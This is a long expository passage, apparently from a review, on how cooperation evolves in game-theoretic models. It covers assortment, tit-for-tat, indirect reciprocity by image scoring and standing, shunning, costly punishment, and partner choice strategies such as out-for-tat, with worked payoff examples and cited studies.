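| Assortment r | Can a rare TFT player invade defectors? | Can a rare ALLC player invade defectors? | ALLC share above which defectors can invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | 63% |
| 0.1 | yes | no | 71% |
| 0.2 | yes | no | 81% |
| 0.3 | yes | no | 95% |
| above 1/3 | yes | yes | none |

Long games with weak assortment therefore favour reciprocators. Once r exceeds c/b, retaliation is unnecessary, because defectors lose even when everyone else plays ALLC. TFT players still earn 9z(1 − r) more than ALLC players when defectors have share z, but this advantage falls to zero as defectors die out. If reciprocity lowers payoffs at all, or errors cause feuds, ALLC then displaces TFT, and defectors still cannot invade.

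The advantage of retaliating also shrinks as r rises, since players meet fewer defectors. According to *Pathways to social evolution* (2012), Marshall and Rowe found that selection for retaliation weakens as relatedness increases. Marshall later traced this to the payoffs in their particular game. In the 2012 model, relatedness strengthens selection for returning a partner's cooperation, which offsets the weaker selection for retaliating.

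Repetition can even hinder cooperation when assortment is strong. The Max Planck Society's announcement, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), reports that reciprocity can then protect uncooperative populations from cooperators. Suppose everyone in the running example cooperates in every other round and defects permanently against any partner who departs from that pattern. Each resident totals about 10.5. An ALLC mutant totals 20 with its own kind but −7 with a resident, so it can invade only if r exceeds about 0.65, compared with one third in a one-round game.

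Errors limit how much repetition helps cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) calculates when players on a network cooperate more than half the time under weak selection. On a large network where each player has four neighbours, this requires b/c above 4 in a one-shot game. In an endlessly repeated game without errors, the threshold falls to 2.33 if players can use any deterministic response to their partner's last move, and to 1.59 if they can also respond to their own. With any errors at all, the first threshold returns to 4, while the second stays below 4 only if errors are rare.

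Movement is also a problem because it mixes clusters with strangers. When Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau gave every player random neighbours from across the grid, the islands of ALLC did not form and TFT did not take over. García replies that human societies are fluid but not completely unstructured, and that a little structure is enough when people meet repeatedly. This argument is stronger for reciprocators than for unconditional cooperators. If movement lowers r from 0.4 to 0.2 in the running example, TFT can still invade defectors, but ALLC can no longer survive without TFT.

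## Shunning: withholding help from those with a bad reputation

Tit-for-tat works only if the same two players meet again, and clusters of cooperators last only if players stay near one another. Yet people also help strangers they will probably never see again. The biologist Richard Alexander explained such help by indirect reciprocity, in which a third party who knows how the helper has behaved returns the help. Players who refuse to help those with a bad reputation can discourage defectors who have never harmed them personally. Whether this protects or eliminates unconditional cooperators depends on how refusing affects the refuser's own reputation.

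### Image scoring

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated 100 players and repeatedly paired them at random. One of each pair, the donor, could help the other, which lowered the donor's payoff by c and raised the other's by b. Every player had a public image score, which started at 0, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player also had a strategy, a number k, and helped anyone whose score was at least k. Scores ran from −5 to 5, so a player with k = −5 always helped and a player with k = 6 never did.

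In one run, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and an average of 2.5 interactions per lifetime, players with k = 0 had replaced everyone else after 166 generations. These players help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as refused.

Mutation made cooperation less secure. When one offspring in a thousand mutated to a random strategy, the population went through the same endless cycle as with tit-for-tat. Strict discriminators took the place of TFT, and very generous strategies such as k = −4 and k = −5 took the place of ALLC. Cooperative periods lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional cooperators from the available strategies.

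A simplified version has only two images. A player's image is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. In each round a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient, and discriminators know a recipient's image with probability q. When they do not know it, they help. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) out-earn defectors (ALLD) if the share of discriminators is above

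c(2 − w)/(bwq).

In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9), this threshold is 41 percent when discriminators know every image, compared with 37 percent for TFT in the repeated game. It is higher because a defector keeps its good image until its first turn as a donor. If discriminators know only half the images, the threshold rises to 81 percent. Discriminators can resist defectors only if q > c/b, which has the same form as Hamilton's condition for helping relatives, with acquaintance in place of relatedness.

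Players in large groups have more trouble learning enough of the others' reputations. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up on average 90 percent of a population of 20, 47 percent of a population of 50 and 18 percent of a population of 100.

Nowak and Sigmund also found that defectors can fail because they invade too often. In a two-round version of the game with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors cannot spread if discriminators make up more than two thirds of the population and the rest are ALLC. If discriminators make up between a half and two thirds, defectors spread at first but then die out, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before. If discriminators make up less than half, defectors take over. Frequent small invasions therefore keep ALLC from drifting above one half, which it has time to do when invasions are rare.

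### The price of a refusal

Under image scoring, a discriminator that refuses to help a defector loses reputation just as a defector does. In the running example, it saves 1 by refusing, but the next discriminator it meets may then deny it help worth 3. ALLC players avoid this risk because they never refuse anyone.

Errors make the problem worse. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, analyses a population in which intended help sometimes fails. If everyone is a discriminator, one failure gives a player a bad image, the next donor refuses that player and gets a bad image too, and so on. In a long enough game, everyone ends up with a bad image. Unconditional cooperators interrupt this chain because their images are nearly always good, so a discriminator can restore its image by helping one of them.

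Discriminators and ALLC players can therefore coexist. When errors occur, selection holds the two at fixed shares as long as there are no defectors. But defectors can replace some of the ALLC players without selection acting against them, and random shocks eventually push the population into general defection. Sigmund cites several models in which players learn more people's reputations as they age. Under suitable assumptions, the mixture of discriminators and ALLC in these models becomes fully stable and drives out small groups of defectors. Unconditional cooperators then survive alongside discriminators, who protect them and are willing to damage their own reputations to do so.

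The usual remedy for the flaw in image scoring is to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. The economist Robert Sugden proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986. Players start in good standing and lose it only by failing to help someone in good standing, so refusing to help a defector doesn't damage their reputation. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed that, when players make errors, standing can make indirect reciprocity evolutionarily stable while image scoring cannot. However, standing requires more information than image scoring, because onlookers must know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

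Standing is one of many possible rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 256 rules that depend on the donor's act, the donor's image and the recipient's image, and found eight that could sustain cooperation when everyone used them. Under all eight, helping a good player earns a good image, refusing a good player earns a bad one, and a good player can refuse a bad player without losing its good image.

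Two of the eight ignore the donor's own previous image. They differ only in how they treat donors who help someone with a bad image. The milder rule, a version of standing, gives such donors a good image, while stern-judging, which Pacheco and colleagues favoured, gives them a bad one.

This difference affects how fast unconditional cooperators decline. Suppose nearly everyone in the running example is a discriminator, 1 percent of intended acts of help fail, and each player is a donor once and a recipient once per round. About 1 percent of players then have a bad image at any time. A lone ALLC player loses about 0.01 a round by helping them. Under stern-judging it also loses about 0.03 because others refuse to help it. Errors favour discriminators under both rules, whereas under image scoring they help ALLC players. Sigmund reports that when discriminators using either rule compete with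 ALLC and ALLD, the population ends up with either discriminators or defectors, depending on where it starts.

Stern-judging also depends more heavily on shared information. In simulations by Satoshi Uchida, players saw only some of each other's acts, and each kept a private list of the others' images. Under stern-judging their opinions became random, so they did no better than if they had tossed a coin to decide whether to help. The milder rule kept most images good. According to an approximation in Sigmund's review, the share of good images is 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the error rate. This share is 91 percent when one act of help in a hundred fails.

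People may not use either rule. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested whether volunteers rely on image scoring or standing. Sigmund cites the experiment as evidence that many players consider only whether someone helped, perhaps because tracking each recipient's reputation takes too much effort.

### A collective action followed by mutual aid

Standing can also support contributions to a common project. Costly punishment can too, but second-order free riders undermine it. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, asked whether withholding help would avoid this problem.

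Their model divides a large population into random groups of n members. First, each member decides whether to contribute C to a collective action, which produces a benefit B that the other n − 1 members share equally. Then the group plays a mutual aid game. In each period, one random member needs help, and every other member can give up c to provide that member with b. Another period follows with probability w. Afterwards, members reproduce according to their total payoff from both stages.

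All members know each other's histories and start in good standing. Anyone who does not contribute to the collective action is in bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing also loses good standing, but can regain it by helping in a later period. There are three strategies:

- Defectors neither contribute nor help.
- Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone in need.
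- Shunners contribute and try to help only those in good standing.

An attempt to help someone in good standing fails with probability e, and a member who fails loses good standing just as if they had refused to help.

A member's contribution benefits only the others, so the sole reward for making it is access to mutual aid. A lone Defector among Shunners saves C but gets no help for the rest of its life. Shunners therefore keep Defectors out when

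((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

Panchanathan and Boyd illustrate the model with n = 100, b = 2, c = 1, C = 5, w = 0.95 and e = 0.05. The first factor is 0.99, because members cannot help themselves. The second is 19, because mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average and 5 percent of attempts fail. The third is 1, the net gain from each act of help. The fourth is 0.9525, because a Shunner in bad standing after an error receives no help. The product is about 17.9, which exceeds the contribution of 5. With the other values unchanged, mutual aid would still outweigh the contribution if it lasted only about 5.6 periods on average.

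### Errors and the indiscriminate Cooperator

Cooperators pay the same contribution as Shunners and keep the same standing, because helping someone in bad standing does not harm the helper's reputation in this model. Whether rare Cooperators can invade a population of Shunners depends only on how the two treat members who have just failed to help. Shunners refuse them and save c, while Cooperators help them and pay it. Shunners resist Cooperators when

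wec > 0,

which holds whenever mutual aid can continue, errors happen and helping is costly. With the values above, a Cooperator spends roughly 0.9 over its lifetime on people whom Shunners refuse.

Without errors, everyone among the Shunners would always be in good standing, so Cooperators would earn the same as Shunners and could drift in. With errors, selection removes the Cooperators. Errors instead give Cooperators an advantage over costly punishers, who must punish after every accident while Cooperators do not. They also give Cooperators an advantage over tit-for-tat players.

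Defectors widen the earnings gap between Shunners and Cooperators, because Cooperators help Defectors in every period while Shunners give them nothing. Cooperators still earn more than Defectors when Shunners make up more than about two thirds of the population, but they never earn as much as Shunners. Cooperators die out from any starting mixture that contains Shunners, whether Shunners or Defectors win.

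### Stable defection and stable bad customs

A population of Defectors is also stable in this model. Without Cooperators, Shunners earn 17.9p − 5 more than Defectors when they make up a share p of the population, so they need about 28 percent to spread. Cooperators raise this threshold by helping Defectors. If 30 percent of the population are Cooperators, Shunners need about 58 percent.

A little assortment can let rare Shunners invade a population of Defectors if mutual aid lasts long enough, much as it does for tit-for-tat. Panchanathan and Boyd add that information about other members must be accurate and widespread. They did not analyse disagreements about who had helped, because the mathematics became intractable.

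The stability condition contains the cost of the collective action but not its benefit. Shunning can therefore sustain any custom that costs members less than they gain from mutual aid, even a harmful one in which B is less than C. If the collective action in the example produced no benefit, Shunners would still enforce it, and each would earn about 12.9 instead of the 17.9 possible from mutual aid alone.

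The model also doesn't explain how the link between contributing and receiving help first arose. Panchanathan and Boyd think a population would probably develop mutual aid before collective action. They therefore added Reciprocators, who do not contribute and ignore whether others do, but help anyone in good standing in the mutual aid game.

Shunners refuse to help Reciprocators because Reciprocators have not contributed. Reciprocators see these refusals as unjustified and stop helping Shunners, so a few Shunners among many Reciprocators lose most of the benefit of mutual aid. The loss is larger in longer games. With a contribution of 1, a collective benefit of 10 and long-lasting mutual aid, Shunners could invade only at very high assortment, such as 0.5, the relatedness of full siblings.

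Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance fluctuations or competition between groups could still shift a population from one norm to the other. When the collective action benefits the group and Shunners can resist Defectors, the initial share of the population that Shunners need to displace Reciprocators is less than half.

### Members who contribute but do not help

In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that the model left out players who might undermine it, such as second-round defectors, who receive mutual aid but do not give it. In his simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once these players enter the population.

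Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply alongside the objection, and the standing rule in their 2004 model is directly relevant to it, because a contributor who refuses to help also loses good standing. In their example, a second-round defector receives help only if it is in need before it has refused anyone. This help is worth about 1.9 on average, so after contributing 5 the defector loses about 3 points overall, while a Shunner gains about 13.

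Second-round defectors could therefore not invade a population of Shunners under the original rules, though they would do well among Cooperators. Fowler's result must depend on treating second-round defectors more leniently than Shunners do.

It is harder to exclude players who contribute and refuse to help those who fail to give mutual aid, but who overlook failures to contribute. While everyone contributes, these players behave exactly like Shunners and can spread by drift. If they became common enough, Reciprocators could skip contributing and still receive help. Errors in the first stage would probably give Shunners an advantage over these players, but Panchanathan and Boyd left those errors out for simplicity.

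### Withholding help or paying to punish

Donors can also use reputation to decide when to use costly punishment. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) let donors help, refuse, or give up α of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's by β. They examined all 64 norms that depend on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, and let nine rules of behaviour compete under each.

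In their model everyone shares the same opinion of each player, but that opinion is wrong with probability μ. A useful measure of accuracy is q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 if reputations are always right and 0 if they are random. Unconditional helpers could not resist defectors under any norm. Two kinds of cooperator could:

- Players who help the good and refuse the bad are stable if q > c/b.
- Players who help the good and punish the bad are stable if q is greater than the larger of c and α, divided by b + β.

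Shunning and costly punishment need different norms. Norms that support costly punishment give a bad reputation to anyone who merely refuses to help, so shunners would do badly under them.

Punishment can sustain cooperation when reputations are too unreliable for shunning to work, because a player with a bad reputation is fined β as well as denied b. It is also wasteful, since honest players with mistakenly bad reputations are fined too. The table gives the average payoff per interaction in the model with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. A population of only defectors earns 0.

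| Wrong reputations | If players refuse the bad | If players punish the bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 27% | not stable | 0.06 |
| 30% | not stable | −0.05 |

With these values, punishment gives the best stable outcome only when between 25 and about 29 percent of reputations are wrong, and it never does if β is 2.5 or more. When Ohtsuki and colleagues let people move to whichever of two groups earned more, the group with the more efficient norm quickly won.

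Players can still end up with punishment as a wasteful norm, because it is stable once established. According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, volunteers who could build reputations punished much less and directed the remaining punishment at free riders. When given a choice, they preferred having both punishment and reputation to reputation alone.

### Who pays for the reputations

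Refusing to help a defector preserves a player's payoff, but finding out whom to refuse may reduce it. In 2013 Suzuki and Kimura found that even discriminators can become second-order free riders, by using the information without giving up any payoff to obtain it. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) reproduce the problem and offer a solution in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*.

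In their model a central system records everyone's reputation, and discriminators may pay k a round to support it. Payers and non-payers help the same people, so they have the same reputation, but the non-payers keep k. The non-payers therefore displace the payers at any positive k. The system then has no funds, nobody can tell good players from bad ones, and cooperation collapses.

The solution is to check payment before each round, much as a utility company collects automatic payments. Anyone who has not paid gets a "nasty" label, and discriminators help only those who have a good reputation and have paid. Nobody has to wait for a defector to appear to find out who is evading the cost. A population of paying discriminators is then stable if

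(1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) > k,

where e is again the chance that help fails. With b = 1.5, c = 1, e = 0.01 and k = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.49, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the paying discriminators win from about 61.5 percent of all possible starting mixtures.

Unconditional cooperators do worst under this system. They do not pay the fee, so discriminators refuse to help them, however much they help others, and they still bear the cost of helping everyone. An unconditional cooperator who also paid the fee would not be refused, but the model does not include this strategy.

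Sasaki and colleagues point out that paying for the system is itself a contribution to a collective action, so their result resembles the one about Shunners. It has the same weakness, because discriminators who pay the fee but help non-payers can drift in when everyone pays. Their preliminary results suggest that errors in the payment stage would stop this drift.

### Defectors who keep unconditional cooperators out

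All the stable cooperative populations described above must keep ALLC from spreading, and most do so with the help of errors. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) describes a population in which a permanent minority of defectors keeps ALLC in check instead.

Their reciprocators follow three rules. A player who received help in the previous round helps its next partner, whoever that is. A player who did not receive help helps only partners with a good reputation, and pays γ to impose a fine β on partners with a bad one. Observers give a good reputation only to players who follow all three rules.

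Under the first rule, reciprocators cannot eliminate defectors. When nearly everyone is a reciprocator, nearly everyone has just received help, so defectors receive help too and earn more than the people helping them. As defectors become more common, fewer players have just received help, and reciprocators become more selective. The two types settle into a stable mixture, unless there are too few reciprocators at the start.

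The next table compares this model with a version that has no punishment, using b = 3 and c = 1. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the punished player's by 1.5.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators in the stable mixture | 50% | 70% |
| Defectors in the stable mixture | 50% | 30% |
| Average payoff | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Reciprocators needed at the start | any positive share | 18% |

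Punishment is worth its cost here because it reduces the number of defectors, although the average payoff remains well below the 2 that everyone would earn if all cooperated. Ohtsuki and colleagues got a different result because their comparison did not include mixtures of reciprocators and defectors.

ALLC players cannot enter either mixture. They help everyone, including defectors, so they get a bad reputation and others treat them as defectors. Because they also lose payoff by helping, they always earn exactly c less than defectors. Without defectors, ALLC players would keep a good reputation, earn as much as the reciprocators and be able to enter by random drift. Sasaki and Uchida therefore call defectors "evolutionary shields".

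The shield still works if following more complicated rules lowers reciprocators' payoff by a small amount d. By the paper's formulas, the mixture survives if d is below about 0.27 with punishment, or below 0.125 without it. But if reciprocators drop the rule of passing on help, the stable mixture with defectors disappears. Any positive d then lets ALLC displace the reciprocators, and defectors take over.

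The model assumes that everyone agrees on reputations and never makes a mistake in assigning them. A single wrong label could lead the reciprocators to penalize a player who had followed all the rules. Sasaki and Uchida leave errors, private opinions and small populations for later work.

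## Leaving a partner who defects

Out-for-tat (OFT) players leave a partner that defects. They need to know only what that partner has just done, whereas shunners have to know how each player has treated others. Other names for the OFT rule include CONCO, Walk Away and MOTH. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, use the term "conditional dissociation" for staying or leaving based on what a partner did.

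Leaving frees a defector to exploit somebody else, so whether it holds defectors in check depends on whom they meet next.

### Why the pool fills with defectors

Players without a partner enter a pool and draw new partners from it at random. Two OFT players who meet stay together and seldom return to the pool, but a defector loses an OFT partner after a single round and soon returns. Defectors therefore make up a larger share of the pool than of the population. Izquierdo and colleagues compare this to Gresham's law, by which worn banknotes circulate while people keep the good ones in their wallets.

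Take the running example, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, and suppose that half the players in the pool are defectors and the rest play OFT. Two cooperating partners stay together until the game ends. Defectors stay with anyone who keeps cooperating and leave anyone who defects. Let V be the total that an OFT player in the pool can expect. Half the time it meets another OFT player and earns 20. Otherwise it meets a defector, loses 1 and, if the game continues, draws again. So

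V = ½ × 20 + ½ × (−1 + 0.9V),

which gives V = 17.3. The table compares this with the totals for a single player of each other type in the same pool.

| Player | Meets an OFT player | Meets a defector | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 20 | −1, then a new partner | 17.3 |
| TFT | 20 | −1, then 0, then a new partner | 16.0 |
| ALLD | 3, then a new partner | 0, then a new partner | 15 |
| ALLC | 20 | −10 | 5 |

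The unconditional cooperator (ALLC) does badly because it never leaves, so once paired with a defector it stays with that defector for the rest of the game. The TFT player loses only one round compared with OFT because the defector leaves once TFT retaliates. If the defector stayed, the TFT player would average 9.5. The defectors' total of 15 also depends on their leaving each other when they meet. If they stayed together, they would earn nothing from then on, and their average would drop to 2.7.

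An OFT player in this pool spends an average of 5.5 rounds with each partner, while a defector spends only one. If new players of the same type replace those whose games end, defectors make up half the pool but only about 15 percent of the population.

OFT cannot keep defectors out completely. A lone defector among OFT players exploits a new partner every round and earns 30 in total, as it would among ALLC players. Defectors lose this advantage as more of them enter the pool. In this example, OFT players earn more than defectors when defectors make up 39 to 94 percent of the pool, or 9 to 91 percent of the population. Defectors therefore increase below 9 percent of the population and decrease between 9 and 91 percent, so the population settles at about 91 percent OFT and 9 percent defectors. Players then average 18.2, compared with 20 without defectors. If defectors start above 91 percent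 of the population, OFT players meet each other too rarely and die out.

At the stable mixture, OFT players spend 94 percent of their rounds with cooperators, and defectors spend 61 percent of theirs with them. The difference is one third, which equals c/b, the level of assortment at which unconditional help breaks even. Players create this assortment by leaving defectors, rather than by staying close together as they do in neighbourhoods. An ALLC player who joined this mixture would average only 8.2, because it would not leave defectors.

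### How long players have to live

Izquierdo and colleagues simulated a population of 400. In each round, players without a partner pair up at random, every pair plays once, and each player decides whether to stay with their partner. Some players then die, and newcomers replace them. Newcomers usually copy strategies in proportion to the payoffs those strategies have just earned, but in the main simulations 5 percent adopt a random strategy instead. The payoffs are those of the running example with 1 added to each.

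A strategy in this model determines whether a player cooperates or defects, whether it leaves after its partner cooperates, and whether it leaves after its partner defects. The eight possible strategies include ALLC players who never leave, OFT, and defectors who stay only with cooperators. Players cannot change their move in response to a partner, which rules out TFT. Izquierdo and colleagues excluded it to see what leaving could do by itself.

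When players lived fewer than eight rounds on average, cooperation almost vanished. When they lived more than 30, the population ended up largely cooperative whatever its starting point. When they lived around 20, the population could settle in either state and sometimes switched between them. Longer lives help because an OFT player may lose several opening rounds while searching and needs time with a good partner to make up for them.

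Izquierdo and colleagues also proved that, with very rare mutation, a stable mixture of OFT players and defectors exists only above a minimum lifespan. In the donation game their condition becomes

w > 4bc/(b + c)²,

where w is the chance that both partners survive a round. In the running example the right-hand side is 0.75, so a cooperating pair has to last more than four rounds on average. TFT needs only w > c/b, or one third, to resist defectors. As lives get longer, defectors become a vanishing part of the population, but their share of the pool never falls below c/b.

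A population in which everyone defects is also stable, and it needs mutants to leave that state. The next table shows the average lifespans, in rounds, at which cooperation becomes possible from some starting points and inevitable from all of them. The figures come from equations that closely match the simulations.

| Newcomers who adopt a random strategy | Cooperation possible | Cooperation from any start |
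|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 38 |
| 1% | 8 | 182 |
| 0.1% | 8 | more than 1,000 |

When there are few mutants, OFT players are too rare among defectors to find each other, much like a lone TFT player. Once cooperation is established, though, mutation reduces it. At a lifespan of 20 rounds, theory with negligible mutation predicts that 86 percent of pairs cooperate, while the simulations with 5 percent mutation averaged 68 percent.

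In one simulation that started with only ALLC players, defectors who stay with their victims soon invaded, and ALLC died out. Those defectors then had too few players to exploit, and OFT took over alongside a minority of them. Defectors put ALLC at a disadvantage to OFT unless they leave after every round, even when their partner cooperated. If all defectors did this, ALLC players would never get stuck with one, would earn exactly as much as OFT players, and could enter the population by random drift. But each ALLC player that entered would benefit any defector who stayed with it.

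The same researchers' earlier model, from 2010, included retaliation. As Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo explain in *Conditional Dissociation. Cyp+By*, a strategy in that model sets a player's opening move and whether it cooperates, defects or leaves after each move by its partner. This allows 18 strategies, including ALLC, TFT and OFT. The population again ended up either with little cooperation or in a partly cooperative state made up mainly of OFT players and defectors. TFT survived only in small numbers. OFT's success in the 2014 model therefore did not depend on the absence of retaliators.

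### Earlier simulations

In the early 1990s Ann Stanley, Dan Ashlock and Leigh Tesfatsion designed a game in which players can choose and refuse partners. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues (1994) explored it with populations of 30 in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player keeps an estimate of the payoff it expects from each other player. The estimate starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and after each encounter becomes 70 percent of the old estimate plus 30 percent of the latest payoff. In every round, a player makes an offer to the partner it rates highest and refuses anyone rated below 1.6.

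With these numbers, a partner who defects once on a cooperator lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.1, which is still tolerable, but a second defection in a row lowers it to 1.47, which is not. A player who defected in every third round could exploit an unconditional cooperator indefinitely without the estimate dropping below 1.6. Ashlock and colleagues noted that predatory players use partner choice to find and keep victims, though refusal limits this. When they let tolerance evolve, populations usually stopped tolerating anyone who defected even once on a cooperator, which is close to playing OFT.

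Most populations reached nearly full cooperation. Nearly all the others settled into defecting once against each partner and cooperating from then on. When partners were chosen at random and could not be refused, many populations never reached full cooperation.

Refusal could also lead everybody in a population to defect a few times and then stop playing. Ashlock and colleagues called these players wallowers. Players who neither made nor accepted offers received 1.6 a round, more than the 1 that two defectors earn from each other. Wallowers appeared when players gave so much weight to the latest payoff that a single defection ended a relationship, and when being refused or staying alone paid nearly as well as cooperation. An option to leave therefore supports cooperation only if being alone pays less than having a cooperative partner.

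Athena Aktipis's Walk Away strategy, published in 2004, has a single rule, which is to move away from a partner who defects. Her players move through a simulated space, so one who leaves a partner has to come across another. Pairs of cooperators last and pairs containing an exploiter break up, so exploiters spend more time alone. Aktipis reports in *How to Walk Away* that the strategy can outperform TFT in this setting and needs fewer initial cooperators to invade a population of exploiters.

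Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006) entered the same rule in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, calling it MOTH after their paper's title, *My Way or the Highway*. The eight strategies included ALLC, ALLD, TFT, a defector that leaves after every game and another that stays until its partner defects. Players whose partnership broke up got a new partner for the next game. After each match, the number of players using each strategy changed in proportion to the strategy's total score.

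Strategies that open with cooperation did well when matches lasted more than about ten games, and those that open with defection did well in shorter matches. When MOTH competed only with ALLC, ALLD and TFT, it was the most common strategy once matches lasted at least four games, and most players used it in longer matches. When MOTH and TFT competed separately against ALLC and ALLD, MOTH averaged about 90 percent of the players in long matches and TFT about 85 percent.

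TFT did better than MOTH in one respect. TFT and ALLC together eliminated ALLD in matches of more than 20 games, whereas MOTH and ALLC never did so at any length. The way the program formed new pairs probably explains this. When only one defector is left, a partner playing MOTH leaves it, but nobody else is unattached, so the program pairs the same two players again. The defector earns 5 in every game, while each player in a cooperating pair earns 3. When there are several defectors, some are paired with each other and their number falls again, but the last one always earns more than the cooperators.

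Joyce and colleagues also tested whether small groups of MOTH and TFT players could invade a population of the other six strategies. At 10 and 20 games per match, MOTH ended up about ten times as common as TFT. ALLC, the unconditional cooperator, also finished ahead of TFT, but this is weak evidence in its favor because it started with 50 players and TFT with at most 20.

### Defectors who rove

A defector who can always find a new partner may never suffer for exploiting the last one. Lee Dugatkin raised this problem in 1991 with a model of a large population divided into patches, where roving defectors can exploit one patch and move to the next before anyone shuts them out. Ashlock and colleagues acknowledged that their populations were too small for this to happen.

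This problem also arises in a single population without patches. Any group whose members all cooperate from the first round can be exploited by a player who defects, leaves and does the same to the next partner. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) points out that TFT, which can be an equilibrium when partners have to stay together, is no longer one when they can leave, because the defector is gone before TFT can retaliate.

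One solution is for new partners to defect in the first round, stay together, and cooperate from the second round onwards. Researchers call the opening rounds a trust-building phase, because staying after a defection shows that a player wants a lasting relationship. In the running example, each partner earns a total of 18 instead of 20. A defector who stays after the opening round, exploits its partner once and then has to find a new one earns 14.2, so it cannot invade.

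One opening round of mutual defection is enough to keep defectors out if w > c/(b − c), which is 0.5 in this example. When help is worth less, the opening phase has to be longer. With b = 2 and c = 1, one round would not be enough no matter how long the game lasts.

Graser and colleagues compared two versions of this strategy. Both defect in the first round and then cooperate. After a later defection, players I will call grim partners defect permanently, while those I will call leavers end the partnership.

 

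When defectors are rare, leaving deters them less than permanent defection does. A lone defector among grim partners exploits one of them once, then earns nothing until the pair breaks up, for a total payoff of 2.7. Among leavers it earns 14.2, because each partner leaves after being exploited and the defector can then exploit the next. When defectors are more common, leaving holds down their payoffs more than permanent defection does, because leavers stay with one another while defectors mostly meet other defectors in the pool.

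Leavers also do better than grim partners in direct competition. A grim partner matched with a defector earns nothing for the rest of the partnership, while a leaver can look for someone better. Graser and colleagues prove that leavers earn more than grim partners along every path on which cooperation eventually prevails. Grim partners earn more only when defectors are common enough to be taking over already.

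Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 with and without the option to leave a partner. Strategies could take almost any form, including long and complicated responses to a partner's past moves, and players knew nothing about a new partner's history. Average cooperation was 42 percent higher with the option to leave, over benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and a wide range of continuation probabilities. That figure depends on the ranges they chose, but cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it for every combination they tried.

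Part of the gain comes from a quicker escape from universal defection. Among defectors who never leave, a player who defects and then leaves earns the same as everyone else and can spread by drift. Once such players are common, a newcomer can defect first, stay, and then cooperate only if its partner has also stayed. It never helps the residents, because they have already left, and it gains whenever it meets another player like itself. This route works however short the partnerships are, whereas the route through suspicious tit-for-tat works only if they are long enough.

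Cooperation still collapses from time to time. Among leavers, a mutant that cannot leave defects in the opening round and then cooperates unconditionally. As long as nobody defects after that round, it behaves like everyone else, so it can spread by drift, and defectors can then invade. Graser and colleagues found that this happens less easily among leavers than among grim partners, unless mutation is so rare that the strategies never mix. When defectors do appear, the leavers' sorting removes more of these unconditional cooperators, which leaves the population better protected the next time.

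An ALLC player cannot join a population of trust-builders. Izquierdo and colleagues describe trust-builders as leaving anyone who cooperates in the opening round, so an ALLC player would lose 1 in every round and never keep a partner. OFT players would do just as badly, since they would leave after the opening defection. Izquierdo and colleagues also note that trust-builders can invade the stable mixture of OFT players and defectors by displacing the defectors, so that mixture lasts only as long as players use fairly simple strategies. In the model by Graser and colleagues, too, every equilibrium is open to indirect invasion. Their model also assumes that players never make errors, which would break up good partnerships by accident.

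### Choosing whom to help by reputation

Roving benefits defectors because new partners know nothing about their past. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) removes that protection by combining partner choice with the image scores described in the previous section. A player's score is 1 if it helped the last time it had the chance, −1 if it refused, and 0 if it has not yet had a turn. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2.

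Roberts simulated 10,000 players in groups of 100 for 10,000 generations. The four strategies were to help anyone, to help anyone whose score was not negative, to help only those with a positive score, and to never help. In one version, the program assigned each donor a random recipient. In the other, donors willing to help could turn down candidates until they found one with a positive score, and were paired with the last candidate if the search failed.

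Players helped in 52 percent of encounters when recipients were random, and the population cycled between cooperation and defection. With partner choice, they helped in 96 percent of encounters, and the rate was stable. The average score of the players who received help rose from −0.13 to 0.92. A donor who can choose its recipient doesn't need to refuse anyone, so it avoids the damage to its reputation that undermines image scoring.

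Cooperation stayed at 96 percent even when each player acted only about once as a donor and once as a recipient in a lifetime, so the result does not depend on repeated meetings between the same two players. It was 95 percent in groups of ten but 71 percent in groups of four, where donors have few partners to choose from. Standing, which excuses justified refusals, produced 85 percent cooperation with random recipients and 96 percent with partner choice. The extra information that standing requires made almost no difference once donors could choose.

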